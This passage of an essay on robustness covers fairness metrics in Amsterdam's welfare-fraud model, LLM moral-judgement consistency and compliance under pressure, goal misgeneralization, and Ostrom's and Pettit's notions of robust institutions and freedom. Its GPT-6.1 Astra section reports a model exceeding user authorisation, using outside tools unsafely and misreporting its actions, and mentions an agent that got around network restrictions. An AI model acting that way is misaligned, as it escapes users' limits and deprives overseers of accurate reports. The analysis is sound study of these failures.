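These experiments use problems from standard test collections, so they don't show how large the gap is for questions that AAVE speakers actually ask. *Disparities in LLM Reasoning Accuracy and Explanations* (2025) also reports worse performance on African American English, but it used a language model to convert text into the dialect. Lin and colleagues had avoided that method because the converting model might have the biases they wanted to measure.

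### Stable and unequal

Suppose a classifier is right for 90 per cent of people in group X and 70 per cent in group Y. The operator then changes something, such as the camera.

| | Group X | Group Y | Gap in points | Change in the gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original camera | 90% | 70% | 20 | – |
| New camera | 89% | 69% | 20 | 0 |
| Faulty camera | 70% | 70% | 0 | 20 |
| Better training data | 90% | 85% | 5 | 15 |

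With the new camera, accuracy is stable for each group and the gap does not change, but people in group Y still face nearly three times as many errors. The faulty camera closes the gap without helping anybody. If any change in the gap counts against robustness, the system looks less robust with better training data than with the new camera.

A tester can avoid relying on an unequal baseline by limiting the gap itself under every condition:

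for all m in D: |a(X, m) − a(Y, m)| ≤ g

where a is a group's accuracy under condition m and g is the largest acceptable gap. A minimum accuracy for both groups is also necessary, or the faulty camera would pass. With g at five points and the minimum at 80 per cent, only the system with better training data meets the standard. Whether accuracy is the right thing to equalise is a separate question.

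### Amsterdam's welfare model

Amsterdam had to choose what to equalise when it built Smart Check, a model that selected welfare applications for investigation. The model calculated a risk score from 15 pieces of information, which didn't explicitly include gender or ethnic background, and flagged every applicant who scored above 0.56. Investigators could ask flagged applicants for bank statements, summon them to meetings and visit their homes, but a flag didn't automatically lead to rejection.

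Lighthouse Reports, an investigative newsroom, spent eight months analysing the model and the outcomes. For the original version, it compared Dutch and non-Dutch applicants in four ways.

| Measure | Dutch | Non-Dutch |
|---|---|---|
| Flags as a share of all applicants | 34.6% | 53.0% |
| False flags as a share of all applicants | 13.7% | 17.7% |
| False flags as a share of applicants who needed no investigation | 25.9% | 43.9% |
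| False flags as a share of all flags | 39.6% | 33.3% |

Non-Dutch applicants do worse on every measure except the last. By that measure the model is biased against Dutch applicants, because a flag on one of them is more likely to be a mistake. The city chose to equalise false flags as a share of all applicants, to spread the burden of needless investigations evenly.

That choice rules out some others. Let r be the share of applicants needing no investigation whom the model flags anyway, and p the share of applicants who do need one. False flags as a share of all applicants are then

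f = r × (1 − p).

The figures imply that p was about 47 per cent for Dutch applicants and 60 per cent for the others. If the model had the same r for both groups, say 30 per cent, f would be about 16 per cent for Dutch applicants and 12 per cent for the others. As long as p differs, both measures can be equal across the groups only if the model makes no false flags.

Lighthouse Reports goes too far when it says that reducing bias by one definition will always increase it by another. A model that made no mistakes would flag 47 per cent of Dutch and 60 per cent of non-Dutch applicants. It would close the last three gaps in the table and narrow the first from about 18 points to 13. But Amsterdam didn't have such a model, and in practice it had to widen one gap to narrow another.

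### Fair in testing, biased in use

The city first tried the original model on applications from April 2021 to March 2022. Experts investigated the flagged applications again, without consequences for the applicants. By the city's chosen measure, the model was 30 per cent more likely to wrongly flag non-Dutch applicants than Dutch ones, and almost twice as likely to wrongly flag people with a non-Western nationality as those with a Western one.

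To correct this, the city changed how much each past case counted in training. It gave more weight to Western applicants whom investigators had considered worth investigating and to non-Western applicants whom they hadn't, and less weight to the rest. This weakened the link the model could learn between nationality and suspicion, and the shares of false flags for Western and non-Western applicants became almost equal. But the gap in false flags as a share of all flags grew substantially, and full-time parents were at a greater disadvantage than before.

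From June to August 2023 the city used the corrected model on all incoming applications. The model was now more likely to wrongly flag Dutch applicants than non-Dutch ones, and 22 per cent more likely to wrongly flag women than men. The analysis by Lighthouse Reports shows that most of the biases had reversed direction, though the Pulitzer Center's *Inside Amsterdam's 'Responsible' Algorithm* (2025) says that some "remained". The city had also hoped for fewer investigations, with more of them justified, but the number rose and the share that found a problem hardly changed. The city shelved the model that November.

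Part of the explanation may be that the training data differed from the live applications. More than half of the training cases were labelled "investigation worthy", while caseworkers had flagged only around 7 per cent of the welfare population. Lighthouse Reports thinks the threshold of 0.56 was therefore too low for live use.

A change in p, the share of applicants who are guilty, can also upset fairness by itself. Suppose r, the share of innocent applicants who are flagged, is 30 per cent in group X and 40 per cent in group Y, while p is 40 per cent in X and 55 per cent in Y. The model then falsely flags 18 per cent of all applicants in each group. If p drops to 10 per cent in both groups, those shares rise to 27 per cent in X and 36 per cent in Y, even though r has not changed in either group.

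This can't fully explain what happened in Amsterdam. The city's correction had made the shares of false flags nearly equal, so if p was still higher among non-Dutch applicants, their r must have been higher too. A general drop in p should then have put them at a disadvantage, as it did group Y, but the opposite happened in the pilot. The mix of applicants may have changed, or the result may be partly due to chance, since the pilot covered only three months. Investigators may also have judged cases differently once their decisions had consequences. The city admitted that the labels involved subjective interpretation, so a change in the investigators' standards would look like a change in the model's bias.

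The evidence has another weakness. Privacy law prevented the city from sharing individual records, so the city ran the journalists' tests itself and sent them the totals. It also couldn't exactly reproduce some of its own earlier figures. The general pattern still matches the city's internal reports.

Amsterdam had consulted experts, run bias tests and asked affected people for their views. According to an article on 1619 Education's website, this followed almost every recommendation in the ethical-AI playbook. The pilot showed that equality on one set of past applications was not robust to live use. The city could establish this only because it had settled on a measure of fairness beforehand. It couldn't use its old procedure as the standard, because human caseworkers had also been biased, wrongly investigating women more often than men.

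### Moral verdicts and how people tell the story

Fairness measures compare outcomes across groups. When someone asks a chatbot who was at fault in a quarrel, there may be no agreed outcome to measure, but a tester can still check whether the verdict changes when it shouldn't.

In one such test, *The Fragility Of Moral Judgment In Large Language Models* (van Nuenen and Sachdeva, 2026) used 2,939 dilemmas from a Reddit forum where people describe a conflict and ask whether they behaved badly. A language model rewrote each story in 11 ways, and four other models decided who was at fault. Two people checked 100 of the rewritten stories and agreed that all preserved the core conflict.

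Small edits, such as a change in the weather, altered 7.5 per cent of verdicts. That is about what chance would produce, since the models changed 4 to 13 per cent of their verdicts when they judged the same text again. Retelling the story from another point of view altered 24.3 per cent. The wording and layout of the instructions mattered even more. When van Nuenen and Sachdeva varied whether the explanation came before or after the verdict, or where the instructions appeared, the verdicts agreed only 67.6 per cent of the time.

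They also let the models answer freely and had another model sort the answers into categories. Only 35.7 per cent of cases then received the same verdict under all three sets of instructions they compared. Some of this disagreement may come from the sorting, because two human annotators agreed on the category for only 66 per cent of a sample with many borderline answers.

A change of verdict can be reasonable. The weather is irrelevant to who was at fault, but a listener might sensibly trust a first-person account less than a neutral one, because people who tell their own story have reasons to leave things out. Another edit added that most people the narrator had talked to thought she had overreacted, and the models then blamed her more. Their opinion adds no detail about the quarrel, but it is some evidence if they know her well. Before counting changed verdicts as failures, the tester has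 to decide which changes to a story are morally irrelevant, so choosing the domain in the formal definition already takes moral judgement.

### What consistency can prove

Van Nuenen and Sachdeva point out that correctness is undefined in normative judgement. Anyone who thinks that a moral question does have a right answer can nevertheless learn something from inconsistency. Suppose a model chooses between two options, one of them right, and then answers again with the options in the opposite order. If its answers differ, exactly one of them is right. When a share c of such pairs differ, the model's average accuracy must therefore lie between c/2 and

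1 − c/2.

The more consistent the model is, the wider this range becomes. A model that never changes its answer may be right every time or wrong every time.

*Consistency Is Not Validity* (2026) reports this measure for a language model before and after training in which it rewarded its own moral arguments. On highly ambiguous scenarios, reversing the options changed 14.3 per cent of its verdicts before training and 6.6 per cent afterwards. If those scenarios had right answers, the model's accuracy was between about 7 and 93 per cent before training and about 3 and 97 per cent afterwards, so training could have raised or lowered it.

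A second test suggests that the model's judgement did not improve much. The test presented conflicts from either side and checked whether the model agreed with whoever was telling the story. It did so in 45.3 per cent of cases before training and 44.0 per cent afterwards. Telling both parties they are right is also inconsistent, so the training made the model steadier under one disturbance but hardly any steadier under another.

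Four examples in the prompt, with no training, worked better. Well-chosen examples reduced the changes from reordering to 2.1 per cent and the agreement with both narrators to 26.8 per cent. Arbitrary examples also reduced the changes from reordering, to 4.3 per cent, but agreement with both narrators was 48.8 per cent. Consistency under reordering therefore seems fairly easy to produce without improving moral judgement.

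### When a model should change its answer

Resisting pressure isn't always good, because the person applying it may be right. A model that never gave way would pass every test of resistance, but nobody could correct it.

In *Right or Wrong, Models Comply*, Kim and Flanigan (2026) tested how nine models respond to pressure towards both right and wrong answers. They told the models that experts or most people favoured a particular answer, without giving any reasons. The harmful compliance rate is how often a model gave up a right answer under misleading pressure, and the beneficial compliance rate is how often it corrected a wrong answer under helpful pressure. The ratio A is the beneficial rate divided by the harmful rate, so it is above 1 if the model follows helpful pressure more readily than misleading pressure.

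| Questions | Harmful compliance | Beneficial compliance | Average A |
|---|---|---|---|
| Factual | 31.8% | 40.2% | 1.58 |
| Moral | 37.1% | 36.8% | 1.04 |

(The last column averages the nine models' separate ratios, so it differs from the ratio of the averages.) Kim and Flanigan concluded that the models didn't distinguish helpful from harmful pressure on moral questions. Asking the models to reason step by step made them comply more with both kinds, and telling them to judge independently made them comply less with both.

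The moral result is weaker evidence than it looks, because before any pressure the models' answers matched the labels in the moral test only 50.3 per cent of the time, about the same as guessing between two options. If the first answers are unrelated to the labels, the "right" and "wrong" answers are effectively two random groups, and pressure should change about the same share of each. Kim and Flanigan found that even confident moral answers were easy to change, but this finding avoids the problem only if confident answers match the labels more often.

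In their experiment, a bare appeal to experts or to the majority changed more than a third of moral answers, at least in somewhat older models such as GPT-4o. They relied on the moral labels in an existing test collection to call a change harmful or beneficial, so a reader who rejects a label would count the same change the other way.

### Skilled at the wrong task

An agent that acts over many steps can fail in a way that a single answer doesn't reveal, because its skills may carry over to a new setting while it pursues the wrong goal. Langosco, Koch and colleagues (2021) demonstrated this in *Goal Misgeneralization in Deep Reinforcement Learning* with CoinRun, a simple video game. They trained an agent by rewarding it for reaching a coin, which was always at the right-hand end of the level. When they put the coin somewhere else, the agent still avoided enemies and obstacles but generally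 ignored the coin and ran to the end.

The agent's capabilities were robust to moving the coin, but its pursuit of the intended objective was not. Langosco and colleagues consider this potentially more dangerous than a loss of skill. An agent that has lost its skills can only cause accidents, but a skilled one can work effectively towards a bad result.

They define the failure in two parts. The agent earns little of the intended reward in the new setting, and its behaviour τ satisfies, on average,

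p_agent(τ) > p_device(τ).

Here p_agent is the probability of that behaviour if the system is pursuing some reward, and p_device is the probability of the same behaviour if the system is a device with no goal. An agent that bumps into walls at random fails the second condition, while one that runs straight past the coin to the end of the level meets both.

An earlier version of the paper called this an "objective robustness failure". In a footnote, Langosco and colleagues say that they took the new term, "goal misgeneralization", from Shah and colleagues, but they don't say why they preferred it. One likely advantage is that it avoids an ambiguity in the old name. The agent's apparent objective, running to the right, was robust in the sense that it survived the change of level intact, but it no longer matched the designers' intention. Shah and colleagues' *Goal Misgeneralization* (2022) still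 describes the phenomenon as a subset of robustness failures.

Another experiment shows why that intention matters. Langosco and colleagues trained an agent to reach a yellow line in a maze, then gave it a choice between a red line and a yellow gem. It usually chose the gem. This is a failure if the designers wanted it to seek lines and a success if they wanted it to seek yellow things. The training didn't distinguish between these goals, and the agent's behavior can't show which one the designers intended.

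Designers who know what they want can train for it more effectively. In CoinRun, putting the coin in a random place in just 2 per cent of the training levels greatly reduced the problem. *Mitigating Goal Misgeneralization via Minimax Regret* (2025) proposes training agents to minimise their largest regret, where regret is the best possible score on a level minus the agent's own score. Suppose the coin is worth 10 points and lies at the end of 999 levels out of 1,000. An agent that always runs to the end misses the coin in the remaining level but still averages 9.99 points, so training for a high average does very little to change its behaviour. Its regret on that level is 10, however, and it can reduce its largest regret only by doing better there.

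The paper proves that an agent can come close to the best average performance and still have the wrong goal, but not if it comes close to the smallest worst-case regret. In its experiments, existing regret-based methods were more robust to goal misgeneralization, although they didn't always find the policy the theory requires. The method still needs a score in which the coin is what matters.

### GPT-6.1 Astra and the limits of a task

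A video game has a score, but the user of a general-purpose agent can rarely spell out everything she wants it to do and avoid. On 28 September 2026 OpenAI said it had shelved GPT-6.1 Astra, a model it had planned to release in October. Rai (2026) reports in *OpenAI shelves next-gen GPT-6.1 Astra model release over safety concerns* that, in internal tests, the model tended to exceed what users had authorised without checking with them. In some tests it also failed to report accurately what it had done. Saachi Jain, OpenAI's head of safety systems, said it "didn't quite meet the bar" on either point.

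Digital Trends' *OpenAI pulls the plug on GPT-6.1 Astra launch*, which relays a Wall Street Journal report, says that the model had meanwhile become better at complex tasks and less inclined to stop before finishing them, but sometimes used outside tools or services even when this could be unsafe. As in CoinRun, the model had become more skilled without reliably behaving as intended. It's unclear whether the cause was the same, and OpenAI still planned to investigate it. Mint's *OpenAI pauses GPT-6.1 Astra release over safety concerns* notes that a different OpenAI model was responsible for an incident eight days earlier, in which an agent got around network restrictions, so that incident isn't evidence about Astra.

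An ordinary robustness claim can be about whether an agent stays within scope. The disturbances are obstacles, such as a locked file or an unresponsive service, that make it tempting for a designer to reward shortcuts. Suppose a user asks an agent to repair a program, and the agent finds a colleague's password that would let it finish the job. A tester can set up 1,000 such situations and count how often the agent uses the password without asking. An agent that behaves well only when nothing stands in its way gives little assurance, much as the philosopher Philip Pettit holds that a true friend's help can't depend on whether it is convenient.

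The tester must also count finished tasks, as in tests of prompt injection, because an agent could otherwise pass by asking permission before every step. Jain told the Wall Street Journal that it was difficult to balance keeping an agent within its scope against letting it push through obstacles. The news reports don't say how often GPT-6.1 Astra went too far, or what rate OpenAI would have accepted.

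If a later model stays within scope in 9,999 of 10,000 tests, OpenAI will have measured very stable conduct without justifying the standard behind the test. One unauthorised action in 10,000 may be tolerable when the agent sorts holiday photographs but not when it can change hospital records. Obedience to a user doesn't guarantee moral conduct either, because an agent that does exactly what a fraudster has authorised passes the test every time.

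## How has robustness been applied to knowledge, institutions and freedom?

Scholars had already taken the word "robust" beyond engineering when the European experts asked in 2019 for AI that is robust from a social perspective. Sociologists had written about socially robust knowledge, researchers who studied farming and fishing communities had written about robust institutions, and the philosopher Philip Pettit had argued that friendship and freedom are robust by nature. Ecologists and social scientists had also argued for years over the closely related word "resilience".

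### Knowledge that outsiders can challenge

In *Re-Thinking Science*, an article that summarises their 2001 book of the same name, Nowotny, Scott and Gibbons describe two ways of producing knowledge. In Mode 1, researchers in each academic discipline set the questions and judge the results. In Mode 2, a changing mix of university researchers, companies, consultants and campaigners works on a practical problem, and people outside science help to judge the work. A project on flooding, for example, might bring together hydrologists, insurers and people whose homes have flooded.

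In an essay in *Problemorientierte Forschung*, a German journal issue on problem-oriented research, Nowotny argues that reliable knowledge is no longer always enough, partly because scientists who convince one another may not convince anyone else. Nowotny (2003), in *Democratising expertise and socially robust knowledge*, adds that experts must deal with issues that are never purely scientific or technical, and that their audience never consists only of other experts.

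The sociologist Brian Wynne studied a case that shows the kind of failure they had in mind. After the Chernobyl accident in 1986, rain left radioactive caesium on the hills of Cumbria, in north-west England. Government scientists expected a ban on selling sheep to last about three weeks, because caesium soon became locked in the ground in the clay soils they knew. But in the acid peat of the hills, the grass kept taking it up, and some restrictions lasted until 2012. The scientists also ran an experiment with sheep in fenced plots. Farmers warned that hill sheep do badly in enclosures, and the scientists later abandoned the experiment.

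The scientists' knowledge was reliable for the soils where they had acquired it, but it failed in a new setting and lost the farmers' trust. "Socially robust" could mean either that knowledge holds in new settings or that people trust it. In the 2001 book, Nowotny and her co-authors say that reliability should mean validity outside "sterile spaces" such as laboratories, which suggests the first meaning. They also distinguish robustness from acceptability, though they call the two connected. But in their article, they say that reliable knowledge becomes socially robust only if society perceives the process of producing it as participative, which sounds more like the second.

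Participation is supposed to help because people affected by research can, from the start, influence which problem researchers study, contribute what they know, and try out the results in their own surroundings. Asking the Cumbrian farmers how their sheep behave could have improved the experiment. A well-run public meeting might instead have persuaded them to believe the three-week forecast, even though it was wrong. Participation can therefore make knowledge more accurate or merely make people more likely to accept it, and anyone who calls knowledge socially robust should specify which they mean.

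### Weingart's critique

The sociologist of science Peter Weingart (2008) complains in *How Robust Is "Socially Robust Knowledge"?* that the book never explains exactly what such knowledge is, or whether the term describes something that exists or something scientists ought to achieve. He also finds the argument circular, because the book says that reliable knowledge has to be socially robust in order to remain reliable. The book first says that the "epistemological core" of science will stay intact, and later says that this core is empty. Weingart thinks the term is popular partly because its vagueness makes an old dilemma look soluble.

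The dilemma is that democratic societies recognise two sources of authority. Politicians have authority because people voted for them, and experts have it because they know something others don't. Weingart argues that giving the public more say in expert judgements ultimately makes those judgements less reliable and less useful for justifying decisions. Giving experts more say in political decisions weakens democratic control.

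Weingart's example is a German commission on the safety of genetic engineering. A Green minister considered the commission too friendly to genetically modified crops, and her ministry split it into two panels. One kept the existing work, while the other dealt with distribution and applied new criteria, such as ethics and the protection of conventional farming. Weingart sees this as an attempt to adapt the advice to the Greens' values while keeping the old commission's scientific reputation. One could also defend the split. Whether conventional farmers deserve protection from pollen is not a factual question like how far the pollen travels, and biologists have no special authority on it.

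The Cumbrian case suggests that Weingart's trade-off isn't universal, because the farmers knew things about sheep that the scientists didn't. His objection is stronger when participants bring interests instead of relevant knowledge. He asks who would represent "society" and expects that, without a clear answer, well-funded lobbies would dominate. He points out that consensus conferences, in which lay people question experts and write a joint report, have no fixed connection to parliaments. He would keep such events, but only to help scientists and the public understand each other better.

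Knowledge can also survive challenges for reasons unrelated to participation. Soler and colleagues discuss "generative entrenchment", Wimsatt's term for when so much other work depends on an idea that scientists can hardly proceed without it. An entrenched assumption may be very stable, but that alone isn't good evidence that it is true.

### Robust irrigation

Elinor Ostrom, a political scientist who won the Nobel prize in economics in 2009, studied how communities share water, fish and forests. *A Framework to Analyze the Robustness of Social-ecological Systems from an Institutional Perspective* (Anderies, Janssen and Ostrom, 2004) examines why some of these arrangements last for centuries while others collapse. A social-ecological system consists of an ecosystem and the people who affect one another through it. On a shared canal, for instance, a farmer who takes more water leaves less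 for the others.

Anderies and colleagues call such a system robust if it keeps some desired characteristics despite fluctuations in its parts or its surroundings. They divide it into four components. In an irrigation system, these are

- the resource, which is the water
- the users, who are the farmers
- the public infrastructure, which includes the canals and the rules for sharing water and repairing them
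- the providers, who maintain the canals and make the rules.

In the simplest case, the users and the providers are the same people. The farmers meet once a year, decide how many days each of them will work on the canal, and can easily see who doesn't turn up. They tend to follow the rules because they made them. Even introducing money can disturb this arrangement, because farmers who pay a tax instead of contributing labour may not find out where it goes, whereas they would notice if they were building the organiser a beautiful house.

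In Taiwan, 17 associations ran much of the irrigation system. Farmers paid fees to their local association, which looked after the local canals, while the government built and operated the larger works. In 1993 the government, with the support of both main parties, began paying the fees for farmers. Farmers then became less willing to volunteer for work or watch over the canals, maintenance declined sharply, and water became more expensive. The subsidy had weakened the link between water users and providers. It may not fully explain these changes, though, because farming was already becoming less important to Taiwan's economy.

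A study of 39 farmer-run irrigation systems in the Indian state of Himachal Pradesh supports this second explanation. When farmers began to earn money elsewhere, some systems collapsed because maintaining them took more work than they were worth. Where irrigation still mattered more, the systems changed their rules and carried on.

Ostrom had earlier identified design principles that long-lasting institutions tend to share. They include clear boundaries, a rough match between what people contribute and what they receive, monitoring, penalties that increase for repeated or serious offences, and inexpensive ways to settle disputes. Anderies and colleagues compare these to feedback control, such as a cruise control system that measures a car's speed and corrects it. But unlike a throttle, which moves whenever it receives a signal, farmers may ignore a rule they consider unfair.

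### The price of robustness and the size of the system

Robust design usually costs something in normal conditions. In an invented example, one canal lets a village harvest 100 tonnes of rice in a normal year but only 40 in a drought. Another canal, with a reservoir that takes up some of the fields, allows 90 tonnes in a normal year and 75 in a drought. If droughts occur in a fraction q of years, the average harvests are

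100 − 60q and 90 − 15q.

The first canal gives the larger average harvest if q is below 2/9 (about two droughts in nine years). But if the village needs 60 tonnes to feed itself, it might prefer the reservoir even when droughts are rarer than that.

Rice harvests are easy to compare in tonnes, but Anderies and colleagues doubt that a whole social-ecological system has one simple measure of performance. They say that researchers must first settle what the system is, which of its characteristics are desirable, and when the collapse of a part counts as the collapse of the whole. For example, Dutch peat diggers drained and removed bogs to supply cities with fuel, mainly in the 17th century, and Dutch society survived the loss of the bogs.

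Anderies and colleagues count a social-ecological system as collapsed only if both the society and the ecosystems it depends on have collapsed. By this very lenient standard, Taiwan as a whole remained robust while its irrigation systems decayed, because its farmers could find other work. Anderies and colleagues see a danger in the standard themselves, since a society may survive by using up one resource after another.

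The word "desired" also doesn't specify whose desires count. Farmers upstream of the Aral Sea got the irrigation they wanted, but people downstream lost the sea they depended on. A measure of total farm output would have hidden this conflict. The design principles are also hard to test individually. In 2001, the political scientist Arun Agrawal pointed out that researchers had proposed more than 30 conditions for successful shared management, and that most studies compare far too few cases to separate the effects of so many conditions.

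Anderies, Folke and colleagues later argued in *Aligning Key Concepts for Global Change Policy* (2013) that local systems grow much more complex as they become linked across the world, and that studying them requires several kinds of theory. They proposed using robustness, resilience and sustainability together.

Robustness, resilience and sustainability need different amounts of specification. A robustness claim, such as "the village harvests at least 60 tonnes in any drought of up to two years", needs a boundary (the village), a performance measure (tonnes) and a set of disturbances (droughts of up to two years). Resilience to a particular shock needs the same. General resilience, the capacity to cope with surprises, has no list of disturbances, so a single performance measure can't settle whether a village has it. Sustainability requires a decision about what to preserve, for whom and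 for how long. A village might meet the 60-tonne standard for decades by pumping groundwater that won't be replenished, which would make its harvest robust but not sustainable.

### The dispute over resilience

The ecologist C. S. Holling gave resilience its ecological meaning in 1973. Roughly, it is how much disturbance a system can absorb before it changes into a different kind. A clear lake can take in some phosphorus from farms and stay clear, but beyond a certain amount algae take over and the water turns murky. The murky lake can be resilient too, since it may stay murky long after farmers start using less fertiliser.

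In 2007 Fridolin Brand and Kurt Jax sorted the many definitions that had appeared since then by how normative they were. Holling's is descriptive, because it applies to clear and murky lakes alike. Others are normative, such as one that equates resilience with long-term flexibility, which its users consider good. Hybrid definitions combine the two. One refers to an ecosystem's capacity to maintain *desired* services, such as clean water or fish, so applying it requires both measuring the services and deciding which ones are desired.

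Brand and Jax acknowledged that vagueness had advantages. They described resilience as a "boundary object", a concept that different groups can share while each understands it in its own way. An ecologist, an economist and a town planner can start a project on a "resilient town" without first agreeing on a definition, but they have to agree on one before they can measure their progress. Brand and Jax worried that the concept was losing its clarity and practical relevance, and they wanted ecologists to keep a clearly specified descriptive version alongside the looser one.

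Suppose a flood hits a town of 1,000 households. A year later, the town's economic output is slightly higher than before, but 300 households, mostly tenants, have not returned because rents have risen. An economist can report that output has recovered, and a planner can report the loss of households. Both may use the word "resilient" in the same report, and a mayor could truthfully quote only the economist's figure. The vague term helps the economist and the planner work together, but it also lets them postpone deciding whose recovery matters.

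Many social scientists object to something close to this. In 2015 Lennart Olsson and colleagues at Lund University compared the use of resilience theory in ecology and environmental science with its use in five social sciences, and found it much less common in the social sciences. They attributed the difference to the theory's basic ideas. Ecologists can often say where a lake ends and what its fish eat, but people may disagree about where a community ends. Talk of a system's "function" also reminds sociologists of functionalism, an older school that explained institutions by how they kept society going, and that critics attacked for neglecting conflict and power. A caste system or a dictatorship may be extremely resilient, and the people at the bottom may have good reason to want it to be less resilient.

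Olsson and colleagues didn't want one theory to cover both nature and society. They recommended that sustainability researchers use established social-science concepts, such as power and agency, alongside ecological ones. Their criticism applies mainly to attempts to unify the sciences around resilience. It is a weaker objection to claims that specify what recovers, from what, and for whom, such as the planner's figure on returning households.

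### Friendship and freedom

In *The Robust Demands of the Good* (2015), Pettit argues that robustness is part of certain goods. Suppose a friend and a neighbour who happens to have a free afternoon give you equal help moving house. The friend would have come even if she had been tired or had received a better invitation, but the neighbour wouldn't have. According to Pettit, the neighbour does you a favour, whereas friendship requires that such favours be secure across a range of possible circumstances. Similarly, he holds that someone who tells the truth only when it suits her isn't honest.

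The range has limits, since a friend doesn't have to help you rob a bank and may stop helping you altogether if you betray her. Deciding which circumstances belong in the range so takes moral judgement. Friendship fits the four-part definition of robustness within that range, with the friend's help as the target. A hospital wants robust accuracy because it expects to use various scanners, whereas the help a friend would have given in other circumstances matters even if those circumstances never arise.

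Pettit gives freedom the same structure. In Henrik Ibsen's play *A Doll's House*, Torvald lets his wife Nora do almost anything she likes, although the law and customs of the time allow him to stop her. Pettit thinks Nora isn't free, because she can act only with Torvald's permission. On this view, freedom is the absence of domination, meaning that no one else has uncontrolled power to interfere in your choices.

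Pettit builds on an argument by Isaiah Berlin, who compared a person's options to doors. Berlin held that a prisoner can't make herself free just by ceasing to want to leave, so freedom requires that even the doors she doesn't want to use be open. Pettit adds that she can't make herself free by charming the guard into unlocking them either, because the doors must stay open whatever the guard wants.

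The philosophers Ian Carter and Matthew Kramer object that freedom depends on how likely other people are to interfere. If a kindly master has a 1 per cent chance of stopping his servant from travelling, while a citizen with full legal rights faces a 2 per cent chance that someone will stop her illegally, the servant seems at least as free to travel as the citizen. Carter and Kramer can still explain much of what is wrong with the servant's position. If she has to flatter her master to keep his permission, she can't both travel and speak her mind, so she has fewer combinations of options.

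Pettit replies that a low probability of interference doesn't make the servant independent, because it still depends on her master's goodwill. The disagreement is clearest in Kramer's example of a gentle giant who could subdue a whole community but has no wish to, and who leaves everyone alone without needing to be flattered. Kramer sees no loss of freedom here, but on Pettit's view the community is at the giant's mercy. The case resembles the choice between measuring a hospital's expected accuracy and measuring its accuracy on every scanner. Engineers can choose whichever measure suits their purpose, but Carter, Kramer and Pettit disagree about what freedom is.

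The domain is also a problem for Pettit. Thomas Simpson argued in 2017 that freedom from domination is impossible, because a large enough group of citizens could always join forces against any individual, whatever the law. Pettit and Frank Lovett replied in 2018. On Pettit's account, only an agent can dominate, and people who might one day organise themselves aren't yet an agent with the power to interfere. This excludes many remote possibilities from the domain, though it may be hard to say when a loose crowd becomes an organised group.

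Pettit also needs to say how much protection is enough, since no legal system can prevent every assault or fraud. He proposes the "eyeball test", which people pass if they can look others in the eye without reason for fear or deference. The test serves as a tolerance, but it depends on local standards of what counts as excessive timidity.

### Institutions for unpredictable people

*Beyond Alignment*, an essay by the AI researcher Pedro Ortega, also discusses the laws and courts that protect Pettit's free citizens. Ortega argues that liberal societies built institutions that can cope with people as they are, having never managed to make them wholly moral or predictable. Courts deal with crimes and disputes, markets combine many independent decisions and tolerate some failures, and elections allow voters to correct a mistake. He also values some of people's unpredictability because it leads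 to new ideas.

Ortega wants to treat advanced AI the same way. He doubts that developers can build a fixed set of human values into a system that adapts to new situations, and would rather help society catch, correct and survive the system's errors. His proposals include constant monitoring, emergency shutdowns modelled on the circuit breakers that pause stock trading, and holding people responsible for the results of the systems they build. Most of this is resilience in the sense of recovery, though surviving an error without serious damage would count as robustness.

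The essay doesn't specify which AI failures institutions could withstand or how much damage would be tolerable. It compares AI with cars and medicines, where regulators can usually study the first accidents and prevent many later ones. That wouldn't work for a failure that did irreversible harm before anyone noticed. Ortega accepts that reacting is a mistake if it's too slow, but he doesn't estimate how much time institutions would have.

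Judging AI by its results doesn't remove disagreements about values either, because regulators have to decide which results are harmful. Ortega has a partial answer to this objection, since regulators may find it easier to agree that fraud is harmful than on a complete set of values. His own essay raises a more serious difficulty. It warns that AI can predict and steer people's choices, and so threaten the independent judgement democracy relies on. If AI manipulates voters, it weakens the elections that are supposed to correct its mistakes. A test of whether institutions are robust would therefore have to include disturbances that damage their means of correcting mistakes.

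### Four parts, filled in unevenly

| What is robust or resilient | Target | Disturbance | Domain | Tolerance |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Socially robust knowledge | Validity outside the laboratory, perhaps also public trust | New settings and challenges from outside science | Open-ended | Not stated |
| A social-ecological system | Characteristics that people want to keep | Droughts, migration, new policies, internal conflict | Chosen for each study | Very wide, if only a joint collapse counts |
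| A resilient lake | Clear water | Phosphorus | Amounts below the tipping point | No change to the murky state |
| Friendship or freedom | Help, or non-interference | Changes in circumstances or in other people's wishes | Set by moral judgement | Little or none within the domain |
| Ortega's liberal institutions | The ability to correct errors and survive them | Unexpected behaviour by people or AI | Open-ended | Not stated |

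The gaps in the row on knowledge could be filled. A ministry could require its forecasts of when sheep will be safe to sell to be right to within a month on every type of soil in the county. It could also require that at least 70 per cent of farmers still follow its advice after a newspaper publishes an opposing expert's view. The three-week forecast for Cumbria would have failed the soil requirement, however many farmers believed it.

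## Does the wider use confuse technical and normative claims?

Critics of the wider use of "robust" worry that if one word covers both the claim that something stays stable and the claim that it is good or acceptable, people will miss the difference. For example, farmers can keep trusting a forecast that is wrong, and a system can keep doing something it should never have started.

The worry contains four separate arguments:

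- Equivocation: people take evidence that a system is stable as evidence that it is acceptable.
- Stretching: a word that covers every good outcome excludes nothing.
- Concealment: choices about whose results count look like measurements.
- Delegation: engineers and standards bodies settle questions of value without a mandate to do so.

The political scientist Giovanni Sartori made the stretching argument about his own field, and several critics of European AI standards make the delegation argument. The equivocation and concealment arguments are reconstructions of what a critic of the word "robust" could say, not a particular author's published position.

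### From "stable" to "acceptable"

An equivocation is an argument that seems to work only because a word changes its meaning partway through. For example, a supplier's tests might show that its software for issuing parking fines is robust, meaning that its error rate hardly changes from one district to another. The city council might have a policy of approving any system that is "robust from a social perspective", meaning that it does no harm. A councillor who reads the test results and the policy may conclude that the software meets the policy, although nobody has tested whether it does harm.

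One reply is that the councillor made the mistake and the word isn't to blame. People cope with many ambiguous words, and she could have avoided the mistake by asking what had stayed stable. Inferring "acceptable" from "stable" isn't always wrong either. If the council has good reason to accept the error rate in one district, evidence that the rate is the same elsewhere is a good reason to accept it there too. But the inference only works if the original rate is acceptable, which the supplier's tests did not show.

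Inferring fairness from stability requires a similar extra premise, that the feature being changed ought not to matter. Freiesleben and Grote report that researchers increasingly evaluate robustness and fairness together, and that some have argued the two converge. In some cases they do. A lending model whose answer stays the same when someone changes the applicant's gender is robust to gender and, in one sense, fair. But a hardship-grant model that gives the same answer whatever the applicant's income is just as stable and probably unfair.

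How often people infer that a system is acceptable because it is stable is an empirical question. Researchers could give one group of officials a report that calls a system robust and another group a report that the system's error rate changed by less than two percentage points, then ask both whether they would approve it. If the first group approved it more often, the critics would have evidence that the word misleads people.

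### A word for every good outcome

By 1970 political scientists were comparing governments all over the world with concepts that earlier scholars had developed in the West. In *Concept Misformation in Comparative Politics*, Sartori (1970) criticized them for "conceptual stretching", which meant making the old concepts fit new countries by letting the concepts become vague.

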